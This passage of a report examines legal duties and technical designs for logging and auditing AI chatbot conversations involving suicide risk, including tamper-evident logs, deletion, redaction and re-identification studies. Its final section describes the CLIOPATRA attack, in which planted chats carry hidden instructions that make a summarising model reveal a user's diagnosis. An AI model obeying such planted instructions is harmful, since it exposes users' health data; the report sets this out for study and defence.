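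A score designed solely to detect suicidal thoughts would qualify for the stricter protection under any sensible limit on the C-184/20 ruling. Critics of the ruling have a good argument for some limit, because almost any data can reveal something sensitive to a reader who tries hard enough. A gap in the invented user's work history, for example, might suggest an illness. If every covering letter counted as health data, the stricter protection would no longer separate sensitive data from the rest.

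### Explaining an automated decision

In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could show how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or the court, which then decides what the person may see.

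This right depends on Article 22, which covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Asking the invented user "are you safe?" probably doesn't qualify, but suspending the account or messaging a relative could. Suppose the software messages a relative whenever the score exceeds 0.90. After a complaint, the company might explain, "Your message scored 0.93. Without a stored note about an earlier crisis, it would have scored 0.60 and we would not have contacted anyone." The company can write this only if it logged the score, the threshold and the note, and either has tested the effect of removing the note or still can.

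Article 22 can apply even when a human reviews the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on the score to decide. Article 22 might therefore still apply if a reviewer approves every alert above 0.90 without reading the conversation. It helps to log whether the reviewer opened the conversation and whether they ever disagreed with the software.

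The ruling concerns the procedure actually applied, so a plausible explanation is not enough. Before relying on the language model's reasoning text as an explanation, the company would have to test whether it reflects that procedure. The company doesn't have to reproduce everything the model computed.

### Why American health-privacy law misses most chatbots

HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, protects health information according to who holds it. It binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, firms that process medical claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of these. If the invented user wrote to a clinic's chatbot, HIPAA would protect the message and require the clinic to record activity in the system that holds it. Companies that offer chatbots directly to the public usually belong to none of these groups, so HIPAA generally would not protect the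 same message sent to a general-purpose chatbot.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, fills part of the gap by acting against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC allegations that it had promised confidentiality but passed customers' email addresses and other data to advertising companies, including Facebook. An email address on a list of counselling customers reveals that its owner sought counselling, so the FTC's argument resembles the Court of Justice's reasoning about a partner's name.

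Amazon's settlement that year over its voice assistant, Alexa, is more relevant to logs. The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and, when parents had recordings deleted, kept the transcripts in some databases. Amazon paid $25 million. A chat company that deleted a conversation but kept the scores computed from it would risk a similar complaint. Since April 2026, companies covered by the federal rule on children's online privacy have also needed a written retention policy, and they may not keep a child's data indefinitely.

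Both cases settled without a trial of the allegations, and neither settlement set a retention period for chat logs. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what happens to the conversations, but it did so for a study, not an enforcement case.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act expressly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, and gives consumers the right to have it deleted. A 2025 Utah law on mental-health chatbots restricts selling or sharing what users type. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

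### California counts referrals

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also concerns companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general-purpose chatbot with memory could plausibly qualify, although its maker might dispute that.

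Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may not contain personal information about users, and the Office publishes the data.

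An operator can produce the count without keeping any conversations, because its software can add one to a counter each time it issues a referral. This is about as little data as a safety law could require, but the count is hard to interpret. It goes up when more users are in danger, when the service grows, when the classifier becomes more sensitive, or when the chatbot refers the same user repeatedly. By OpenAI's tally, Adam Raine's repeated referrals alone would have added more than 100.

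Two operators can publish the same number of referrals even if one reaches far more of the people at risk. In an invented example, each operator has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, and issues 11,335 referrals, one per person. The first uses the classifier from the earlier example and reaches 1,350 of the people at risk, while the second picks users at random and reaches about 17. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should rule out random selection, but no one could detect it from the published number.

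SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. To defend itself, an operator would want to prove that it issued a referral to that user on the night in question, which it can't do with only a count of referrals. The right to sue therefore gives operators a reason to keep much more than the reporting rule requires. A log entry with the time, the account and the protocol version would help the defence without storing the user's words, but it would still be health data in Europe under the reasoning in C-184/20.

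### Two orders in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. Two orders in that litigation concern ChatGPT conversations, and press reports often confuse them.

| | Preservation order | Production order |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 May 2025 | 7 November 2025, upheld on 5 January 2026 |
| What OpenAI had to do | Keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted | Give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations |
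| Which conversations | Those due for deletion while the order was in force | A random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Who received them | Nobody outside OpenAI under this order | The plaintiffs' side, under confidentiality rules |

The preservation order overrode OpenAI's usual practice of deleting chats within 30 days of a user's request. It did not cover customers on the Enterprise plan or developers with a zero-retention agreement. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved.

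The 20 million conversations are a separate sample, which the publishers wanted so they could measure how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the judge ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. The sample ends about six months before the preservation order begins, so a conversation from June 2025 that a user deleted the same day could be in the preserved data but not in the sample.

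Both orders affected users who had nothing to do with the dispute. The preservation order blocked deletions they had asked for, and the production order meant that strangers might read some users' conversations. The preservation order was also of little use for auditing crisis replies. It covered "output log data" because the publishers cared about what ChatGPT wrote, and that phrase doesn't obviously include self-harm scores or rejected drafts.

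### Privilege for conversations with an AI

Legal privilege lets a person keep certain conversations, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges in New York, claimed it for documents he had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude while preparing his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* in February 2026, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. The separate protection for material prepared for litigation didn't apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work. Rakoff left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had told a client to use the chatbot.

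The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a plaintiff's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. She was representing herself, so no lawyer needed to direct her. The judge also reasoned that typing into a tool did not disclose her work to the other side. Both rulings concern preparation for a court case, so neither covers a person who confides distress to a conversational agent.

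The nearest existing protection for that is the psychotherapist-patient privilege, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). An on-duty police officer had killed a man and later talked to a licensed social worker. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that patients would say less without a privilege, which means that much of the evidence would never exist anyway. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a similar "AI privilege", saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

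The argument from *Jaffee* is weaker for chatbots, because millions of people already confide in them without a privilege. But if many of these people do so because they wrongly expect confidentiality, a privilege would protect a habit that now depends partly on that mistake.

A stronger objection is that a privilege would keep conversations out of court but wouldn't stop a chat company from letting staff read them or using them to train models. A therapist, by contrast, has a licence and a professional duty of secrecy. A broad privilege would also hide evidence of crimes, such as the student's question about the damaged cars in Missouri. And a privilege might not have helped R.K.C., because American courts often treat the therapist privilege as waived when people sue over their own mental health.

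The privilege's effect also depends on who could invoke it. If it belonged only to the user, a dead user's representative could waive it, and a family like the Raines could still use the conversations. If the company could invoke it too, the company could withhold evidence of its own mistakes. A narrow privilege for users seeking emotional support, with exceptions for serious danger and for claims against the company, would be easier to defend than Altman's comparison. It would have to cover the scores and stored notes as well as the conversations, or the other side could ask for the scores and notes instead.

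### Which duties really conflict

The AI Act's six-month minimum and the GDPR's limit on storage are mostly compatible. The Act's retention rule applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure exempts data that European law requires a company to keep. A triage service can keep the required events for six months and delete the rest sooner. The count that California requires doesn't conflict with deletion either.

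The right to an explanation doesn't require a company to keep everything forever, but it may affect which records the company can delete first. In the Rijkeboer case (C-553/07, 2009), decided under pre-GDPR law, the city of Rotterdam kept a resident's data for a long time but deleted the record of who had received it after one year. The Court of Justice held that such a gap was unfair unless keeping the record longer would be an excessive burden. There is much the same gap if a chatbot stores the note "user has a history of depression" for three years but deletes the note's source after 30 days. The company can close the gap by keeping the source longer or deleting the note sooner.

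A legal duty to log is a basis for processing ordinary personal data, but it is not by itself one of the exceptions for health data in Article 9 of the GDPR. The AI Act expressly allows companies to use sensitive data to detect bias, with safeguards, but Article 12 of the Act contains no equivalent for logs. A clinic can probably rely on the GDPR's exception for care. A commercial crisis service outside the health system might have a duty to log but no clear permission to log the risk score, which is the entry an auditor most needs.

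Court orders from outside Europe can conflict with the GDPR. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, for a copyright case. When issued, the order had no exception for European users. It is not a legal obligation under the GDPR, which recognises only obligations in EU or member state law. OpenAI could rely on the exception for legal claims, but that covers only data necessary for a claim. A copyright case seems unlikely to need every European user's deleted chats, including those about suicide.

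The most difficult conflict may arise before anybody sues. American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and can penalise it for losing that evidence. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, but keeping everyone's conversations in case one user sues goes well beyond what is necessary. Suppose the invented message had scored 0.93 and the chatbot had replied with tips on covering letters. The next morning, the user asks the company to erase the conversation. Nobody expects a lawsuit, so European law probably requires the company to delete it. If the user dies a week later, the company will already have deleted the best evidence of its failure.

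## How can a log be protected from alteration and still allow deletion?

Suppose the invented user's family sues, and the company produces a log in which the message scored 0.04. The classifier may have given it that score, but the log has been on the company's servers for months, and several employees could have edited it, perhaps including the engineer who chose the threshold. The family can't tell whether anyone did. Even an honest company has a reason to want independent evidence that the log is unaltered, because it can't prove this on its own.

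Nian and colleagues compared earlier approaches to evaluating, controlling and auditing AI systems and found that only two protected their records against undetected changes.

### Linking the entries

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets entries be added but not changed or deleted. It prevents accidents and casual edits. But the storage's administrator can usually lift the restriction or replace the log with an edited copy, and nothing in the entries would reveal the replacement.

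A hash chain stores evidence of alteration in the log entries themselves. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint together.

A toy hash function, much simpler than a real one, shows the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses an agreed value, here 10, in place of a previous fingerprint. For entry 2 in the table, 80 × 3 + 41 = 281, so the fingerprint is 81.

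| Entry | As written | Fingerprint | With the score altered | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold: 50 | 80 | Threshold: 50 | 80 |
| 2 | Score: 41 | 81 | Score: 4 | 44 |
| 3 | Crisis panels shown: 0 | 43 | Crisis panels shown: 0 | 32 |

If someone changes only the score in entry 2, from 41 to 4, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint of 81. If they correct that fingerprint to 44, entry 3 no longer matches its own, which should now be 32. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log.

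In the toy example, a changed score can easily produce the same fingerprint, since 141 would also give 81. SHA-256, the hash function that most of these systems use, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has publicly shown two different inputs that share one.

Recalculating a whole chain is quick, though. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a protected log for agents that use tools, measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record and chain an event. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute. A forger can also delete entries from the end. In the toy example, deleting entry 3 leaves two entries that still match. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, reports a short test of its own chain. The check caught changed entries and forged signatures but missed entries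 deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

### Signatures and an outside witness

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign an entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An engineer who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't sign a forged entry.

Signatures don't protect the log against the company, which has the private key and can sign a rewritten log. Nian and colleagues rank signed entries highest on their integrity scale, above append-only storage and hash chains, because outsiders can check them without relying on the original system. That ranking is reasonable if the concern is an intruder, but the scale needs one more level to cover alteration by the company itself.

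The company regularly gives an outside party the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to keep, without showing it any conversations. In the example, the outside party would hold "43, three entries". If the company later altered the score and rebuilt the chain, the last fingerprint would be 32 instead of 43. If it cut off an entry, the count would no longer be three.

*Agent Flight Recorder* compares whom an auditor has to trust under several arrangements.

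| Arrangement | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| No outside record | The company |
| A signed fingerprint | The signing key |
| A transparency log, usually a public list that anyone can check | The operator of the list |
| A timestamp authority, which signs and dates fingerprints | The authority |
| A blockchain, a shared ledger kept on many computers | That the network keeps running |

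*Agent Flight Recorder* favours the blockchain because anyone can check it without prior agreement, though it costs more per event than the others. For a chat company, a timestamp authority that the company doesn't control would probably be enough. How often the company submits a fingerprint matters more than which service it uses. If it does so every hour, on the hour, it has 20 minutes to rewrite the entry for a message sent at 1:40 a.m. The risk is small when the harm comes to light weeks later, but larger if staff realise at once that something has gone wrong.

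The chain also has to continue across restarts. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds controls on agents' tools into an operating system, guarantees the chain only from one start of the machine to the next. If somebody removed a whole session, the remaining chains would still match, so detecting the removal would require a separate record of the sessions.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

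To check entry 2 against a lodged fingerprint, an auditor has to recalculate the chain through every later entry, and in a chat service most of those entries belong to other users.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed a tree structure in 2009 that avoids this, and Nian and colleagues credit their work as the cryptographic foundation for protecting evidence. Take four entries, A, B, C and D, and write h for the hash function. The software first calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair, and finally one for the two pairs, called the root:

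h(AB) = h(h(A), h(B))

h(CD) = h(h(C), h(D))

root = h(h(AB), h(CD))

The company lodges only the root. To prove that C belongs to the log, it gives the auditor C, h(D) and h(AB). The auditor calculates h(C), combines it with h(D) to get h(CD), and combines that with h(AB). If the result equals the lodged root, C was in the log when the company lodged the root. The auditor does not need to read A, B or D. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs 20 fingerprints, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

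The tree also lets an auditor check that a newer log still contains the old one unchanged. When the log grows from four entries to eight, the old root becomes the fingerprint of the new tree's left half. The company supplies the fingerprint of the right half, and the auditor combines the two to get the new root. The same method works for logs of other sizes but needs a few more fingerprints.

A company could still keep two logs and show one to a regulator and the other to a family. Each log would pass the check against its own root, so everyone has to get the root from the same outside source or compare the roots they received.

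### Three designs for AI systems

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hash-chained log and a small open-source library that implements part of it. Each entry records the event's identifier, time and type, the system and the person or program involved, and the model, dataset and deployment. It also holds free-form details, the previous entry's fingerprint and its own. People's decisions go into the same chain. When somebody approves a release or waives a usual control, the software prompts for the owner's name and the reasons. An auditor of the invented conversation could use such an entry to find out who approved the threshold of 0.50.

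Ojewale and colleagues state that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log. The ATI test suggests that replaying a plain chain would not reveal shortening, since the remaining entries still match after somebody cuts off the end. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype relies on the chain alone, so anyone who can write to the file could also rebuild the chain. They suggest signatures and outside timestamps for more serious use. They call the overhead modest but give no measurement. The prototype does not cover confidentiality, so a company that logged chat data this way would have to add access controls and encryption itself.

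Aegis, the program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, already signs and chains its log entries. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents it as both a firewall and an audit layer. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls taking no more than 14.7 milliseconds and 99% no more than 23.1. Those times include sending the call to a separate service, scanning it for risks and applying the operator's rules, so protecting the log accounts for only part of the delay. In the ATI test, all the identity, permission and signature checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. The developers of both systems made these measurements themselves. The more serious limit for chat is that Aegis intercepts only tool calls, so it signs nothing when the chatbot answers without using a tool.

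The third design is meant to become a common format. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In the first version, from February 2026, a record gives its format version and identifier and contains a session. The session names the model and its provider and lists entries of five types:

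- messages from the user or the agent
- tool calls, with the tool's name and input
- tool results
- reasoning text, which may be encrypted
- system events, such as the start of a session or a change of permissions

A signature covers the whole record, but much of the rest is optional. A message entry must show whether it came from the user or the agent, but it can omit the time and the text. The record has no specific field for a classifier score or an inferred belief. A company could record the score of 0.41 as a system event under a name it chooses, but that has the same weakness as the free field in the draft standard for robots.

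Birkholz and colleagues issued a second version of their draft on 31 August 2026, two days after the first expired. IETF drafts last at most six months unless someone revises them, and the IETF considers them work in progress, so no company can yet claim to follow a finished standard.

### Deleting an entry without breaking the chain

Suppose the invented user exercises the right to erasure and the company removes entry 2 from the toy chain. The fingerprint of entry 3 should now be 40, because 80 × 3 + 0 = 240, but the log has 43. An auditor sees a broken chain and can't tell whether the company honoured a request or destroyed evidence. If the company rebuilds the chain to close the gap, the last fingerprint no longer matches the one it lodged outside.

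Birkholz and colleagues briefly suggest a way round this, which is to keep personal data apart from the audit trail and retain only a cryptographic commitment to it. A commitment is a fingerprint that fixes the content without revealing it. In practice, the scheme could work like this:

1. For each entry, the software generates a random key and a salt, which is a long random number.
2. It encrypts the content with the key and stores the result outside the chain.
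3. It calculates a fingerprint of the salt and the content together, and puts only that fingerprint in the chain.
4. When the user asks for deletion, the company destroys the key and the salt, along with the encrypted content where it can reach it.
5. It adds a new entry to the chain recording the deletion, with the date and the reason.

The old fingerprint stays where it was, so the chain still matches. Destroying the key also makes the encrypted content unreadable in every backup, even if the company has copies on dozens of machines. The company must also have destroyed any backups of the key.

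Each entry needs its own encryption key so that the company can delete one message, by destroying its key, without losing others. Scores and memory notes derived from the message need to be deletable in the same way. Otherwise the company would destroy the sentence "I don't see the point of any of it any more" but keep the note "user feeling discouraged".

Slides on the IETF draft *Verifiable Agent Conversations* describe removing a single line of reasoning that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the record. They advise splitting the record by tool call if the company expects to make such removals. If one signature covers the full text of a session, removing a line invalidates the signature.

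### Why the fingerprint needs salt

Although SHA-256 can't be run backwards, anyone who has a text's fingerprint can guess the text, calculate the fingerprint of the guess and compare the two. A classifier score with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so at most 101 guesses reveal it. Short messages are not much safer. An ordinary laptop can test a million common phrases in about a second, and someone who knows the user, such as an opponent in a custody dispute, could make better guesses.

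The salt makes guessing impractical because an attacker would have to guess both the message and the salt. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all with a single guessed phrase would take about 10²² years at a billion attempts a second. Each message needs its own salt. If the company uses one for the whole log, anyone who learns it can start guessing again, and identical messages from two users get identical fingerprints. The company also has to keep each salt secret and destroy it together with the key, because an attacker who had the salt could test guesses against the fingerprint even after the encrypted text had become unreadable.

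Without salt, the tree proof has the same weakness. An auditor checking entry C receives the fingerprint of entry D. Entry D may belong to a stranger, and the auditor could use the fingerprint to check guesses about what the stranger wrote.

### What an auditor can still prove

| Question about the deleted entry | Can the auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was there an entry at this place when the company lodged the fingerprint? | Yes |
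| Has anybody altered the entries around it? | Yes |
| When did the company report deleting it, and why? | Yes, from the deletion entry |
| What did it contain? | Only if somebody kept both the content and the salt |
| Has the company destroyed every copy of the key? | No |

The auditor can compare the number of deletions with the number users requested. She can also see whether the company deleted an unusual number of entries just after it received a complaint. But if a deleted entry contained the classifier score, she can no longer check any rule that depended on that score.

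The fourth row allows a partial remedy for the user who asks for erasure and dies a week later. Before deleting the entries, the company could offer the user a copy with their salts and tree proofs. The family could then show that the log had contained a score of 0.93, even after the company had deleted it. But the copy would be a sensitive file on the user's laptop, where the police, a partner or a thief might find it. The user may also want every copy gone, so the company should ask first.

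The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because a company can't prove that no copy of a key exists. An outside inspector could check how the key store works and when its backups expire, but beyond that the user has to trust the company.

### Whether the remnant is personal data

European data-protection law covers information about anyone who could reasonably be identified. While the company has the content and the salt, it can link the fingerprint to the user, so the fingerprint is almost certainly personal data. Once the content, salt and key are gone, nobody can learn anything from the fingerprint alone, and there is a good argument that it is no longer personal data. A regulator might still disagree if it doubted that the company had destroyed every copy.

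A chain entry usually contains more than the fingerprint. If it also includes an account number and the type "self-harm score", it still reveals that the software rated this person's messages, and possibly that the messages raised concern. Birkholz and colleagues point out that session identifiers let people link records over time, and that somebody who can't read the content may still infer how often and how long a user talks to an agent. The header of their format exposes the session identifier and start time even when the company encrypts the record. An exact time such as 1:40 a.m. may be enough to match an entry with other server logs.

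The permanent part of each entry should therefore contain very little, perhaps a sequence number, the hour and the salted fingerprint. The account number and the type of entry can go in the encrypted part. If the company uses an outside witness, especially a blockchain that nobody can edit, it should submit only a root that covers many users' entries, never the fingerprint of a single message.

### False and missing entries

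These protections don't ensure that an entry is true. If the classifier malfunctioned and returned 0.04, or an employee changed the score before the software recorded it, the chain preserves the wrong number. The IETF slides state that a signature identifies the signer but doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. The draft's first goal is to assure that a recording matches the actual conversation, but its security section says that nobody can detect changes made before signing, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries.

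The format therefore has a field that identifies the recording program separately from the agent. This is sensible, but the field is optional and the same company may run both programs. The draft also requires a signature only at the end of a conversation or at defined checkpoints, so a long conversation with few checkpoints leaves more time for changes before the log is signed.

Missing entries are harder to detect than false ones. Sequence numbers expose a gap only if the software had already assigned a number to the missing entry. If it never logged a rejected draft, the numbers remain consecutive. A regular heartbeat can show that the recorder was running, but not that it recorded everything. The best check is a record that the company doesn't control. If the user's phone shows a message at 1:40 a.m. and the log has no entry for it, the log is incomplete. Scores and rejected drafts can't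 be checked this way because no outside copy of them exists.

### When the log is gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, because someone copied it into an email or the logs were lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify which of several agents wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, the software uses the key to make some fragments of text slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but an auditor who has the keys can look for each agent's pattern.

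In a simplified version, the key marks half of all possible fragments as favoured at each step. Ordinary text of 200 fragments would contain about 100 favoured ones, so 120 in the agent's text is unlikely to be chance. In a reply of 20 fragments, the expected number is 10, and finding 12 could easily be luck. The actual method adjusts the probabilities in a more complicated way. The auditor moves a window along the text, scores each agent's key in every position, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

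In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues tested their own method on groups of four to six agents, and it assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the text fragments to the right agent. In a harder test, on records of failed tasks with all the agents' names removed, it identified the responsible agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. An auditor using it would still be wrong about three times out of four. The tests also assumed that the agents were honest and the auditor had every key. A company that wants to identify agents this way has to build in the signal the method relies on before the text is written.

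In the invented conversation, the method might help confirm that the chatbot wrote the reply about covering letters if someone claimed that the user had edited a copy. A short reply might contain too little signal for this, though. The method can't recover the score, the threshold or the rejected draft, because the text contains no trace of them.

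## How can auditors check an agent while seeing less of its users?

A tree proof lets an auditor check one entry without reading other people's, but she still has to read that entry. To find out how often a chatbot misses disclosures like the invented one, she might have to read thousands of conversations. Nian and colleagues list several ways to reduce this exposure, including selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but they haven't established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. Until somebody tests the methods against each other, the practical approach is to work out which audit questions can still be answered under each one.

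### Removing names and details

Redaction software searches for names, addresses and similar details and replaces them with placeholders. In the invented conversation, it would remove the name and address from the covering letter and leave the message and reply unchanged. An auditor could then judge whether the reply suited the message, but the work history in the letter might still identify the user.

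Researchers usually don't know who wrote real conversations, so they have difficulty measuring how well redaction works on them. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public web pages about a real person who had identified themselves on Reddit. They then told AI agents to name the person. The five best of 15 agent configurations each succeeded on 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then took a sample of interviews in which agents had identified the person and masked the remaining named entities, such as places and organisations. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

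That figure doesn't apply to chatbot users in general, because everyone in the test had a public web presence and the sample contained only interviews that agents could already identify. Wen and Li searched for matches to 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in anonymised form. They found 43 matches, or 3.4%, but had no list of true identities to check them against.

They also replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, which halved the agents' average accuracy. This method would be a poor choice for an audit. If the software changed "looking for work" to "looking for a flat", the auditor couldn't tell why the chatbot had offered tips on covering letters.

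Someone who already has other messages from a person may be able to identify that person's anonymous conversations without a web search. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real prompts from more than 25,000 users. The researchers turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and matched anonymous conversations to the known ones with the nearest embeddings. They limited false matches to at most 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations in the collection. At that setting, the attack linked at least one conversation to the right user for up to about 10% of general chatbot users and 50% to 75% of coding assistant users. The coding group had only about 30 people, who may have been easier to match because programmers return to the same projects.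 Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style did little to prevent matches.

These attacks link a conversation to an account, not necessarily to a name. An opponent in a custody case who had one of the user's conversations could use such an attack to find the rest in a leaked audit file. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports one case in which an agent also found a name. The agent combined hints about location, employer, research topic and dates from masked ChatGPT logs, and correctly named a member of a group of at most 12 people.

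Redacted text can also be used to make new guesses about users. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. On a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Place names may have stayed in the text and inflated the country score, because the methods section describes using name-detection software only to count disclosures. The model also made systematic errors, classifying half of the women as men and placing nobody aged 45 or over in the right bracket. An auditor who used such a model to read redacted logs could add false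 beliefs about users to the ones she was checking.

Telling a model not to identify anyone gives limited protection. In Wen and Li's test, privacy instructions cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had found it while searching. An auditor should therefore treat redacted conversations as personal data and not give web access to any model that reads them.

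### Keeping the numbers, or only some of the text

A company can instead delete the conversation and keep the score, the threshold and the action taken. An auditor could then check that the invented message scored 0.41 against a threshold of 0.50 and that the software showed no crisis panel. But she couldn't run a better classifier on the deleted message or tell whether 0.41 was a sensible score.

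Even an auditor who sees only numbers needs some way to link them to a person in order to see a pattern. For instance, the alleged rise in Adam Raine's weekly flags wouldn't be visible in a log without account codes. Macharia, Misoi and colleagues (2026) accept this loss in *Enhancing Mental Wellness in Kenyan Adolescents and Young People*, their protocol for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot doesn't deliberately collect names or telephone numbers, so the researchers have limited means of linking one person's chats over time and can't contact someone directly after a worrying one. A code that changes every three months would be a compromise, preserving a pattern over several weeks without building up a record of several years.

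Another option is to keep everything briefly and then delete it unless something triggers longer storage. The trigger could be a high score, a complaint or a report that the user has died. The company should then save the whole conversation, because the harmful reply may come well before the message that triggered storage.

A classifier's score alone is a poor trigger for keeping text, because the score would then determine which evidence auditors have for judging the classifier. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 users, a log that kept text only for flagged users would have no text from the 150 people at risk whom the classifier missed.

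Random samples can catch such misses, but they are inefficient when the misses are rare. Suppose each user has one conversation. If auditors read 1% of the 988,665 unflagged conversations, they read about 9,900 and find 1.5 missed cases on average. There is a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) that they find none. They could do better by reading more of the near misses. In this invented breakdown, 120 of the 150 missed cases scored between 0.30 and 0.49:

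| Score | Conversations | Missed cases | Share sampled | Conversations read | Missed cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.49 | 20,000 | 120 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 12 |
| Below 0.30 | 968,665 | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 969 | 0.03 |

The auditors now read fewer than 3,000 conversations and find about 12 missed cases, but they will probably learn nothing about messages that the classifier scored very low. If it gives 0.08 to everyone who expresses despair in slang, this sample is unlikely to reveal the error. The log also has to include the sampling rates, so that auditors can weight their findings and nobody can secretly select conversations that make the agent look good.

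Sampling also reduces users' privacy. Most of the people whose conversations auditors read did nothing to prompt a review, and a company should tell users that auditors may read their conversations.

### Summarising many conversations at once

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, has language models read the conversations so that people see only summaries. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

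1. A small model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups that are too small, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model reads a random selection from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and only those graded 3 or higher pass.

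*Clio* (2024) reports that its system recovered the known mix of topics in an artificial collection with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups containing private data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, three outside research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed and ran their own studies with the system in spring 2026.

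*CLIOPATRA* shows how an attacker could get round all four steps. Suppose an attacker knows that a user is a 34-year-old woman with a fever and wants to learn her diagnosis. The attacker submits copies of a chat about such a patient, one fewer than the minimum group size. If the real chat is grouped with them, the group is just large enough to be kept. The copies also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to state the disease. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own replica of the system, with invented medical chats as targets. They extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targets, and the answers the attack gave were nearly always right. The success rate fell as the number of other chats grew.

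Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about their attack, and the company acknowledged the general risk and listed measures it was exploring. Anthropic also commissioned an outside privacy audit of the 2026 pilot, and the testers couldn't identify any users. The researchers object that this audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations. They are right that it doesn't rule out their attack, though nobody has shown the attack working on the live system.

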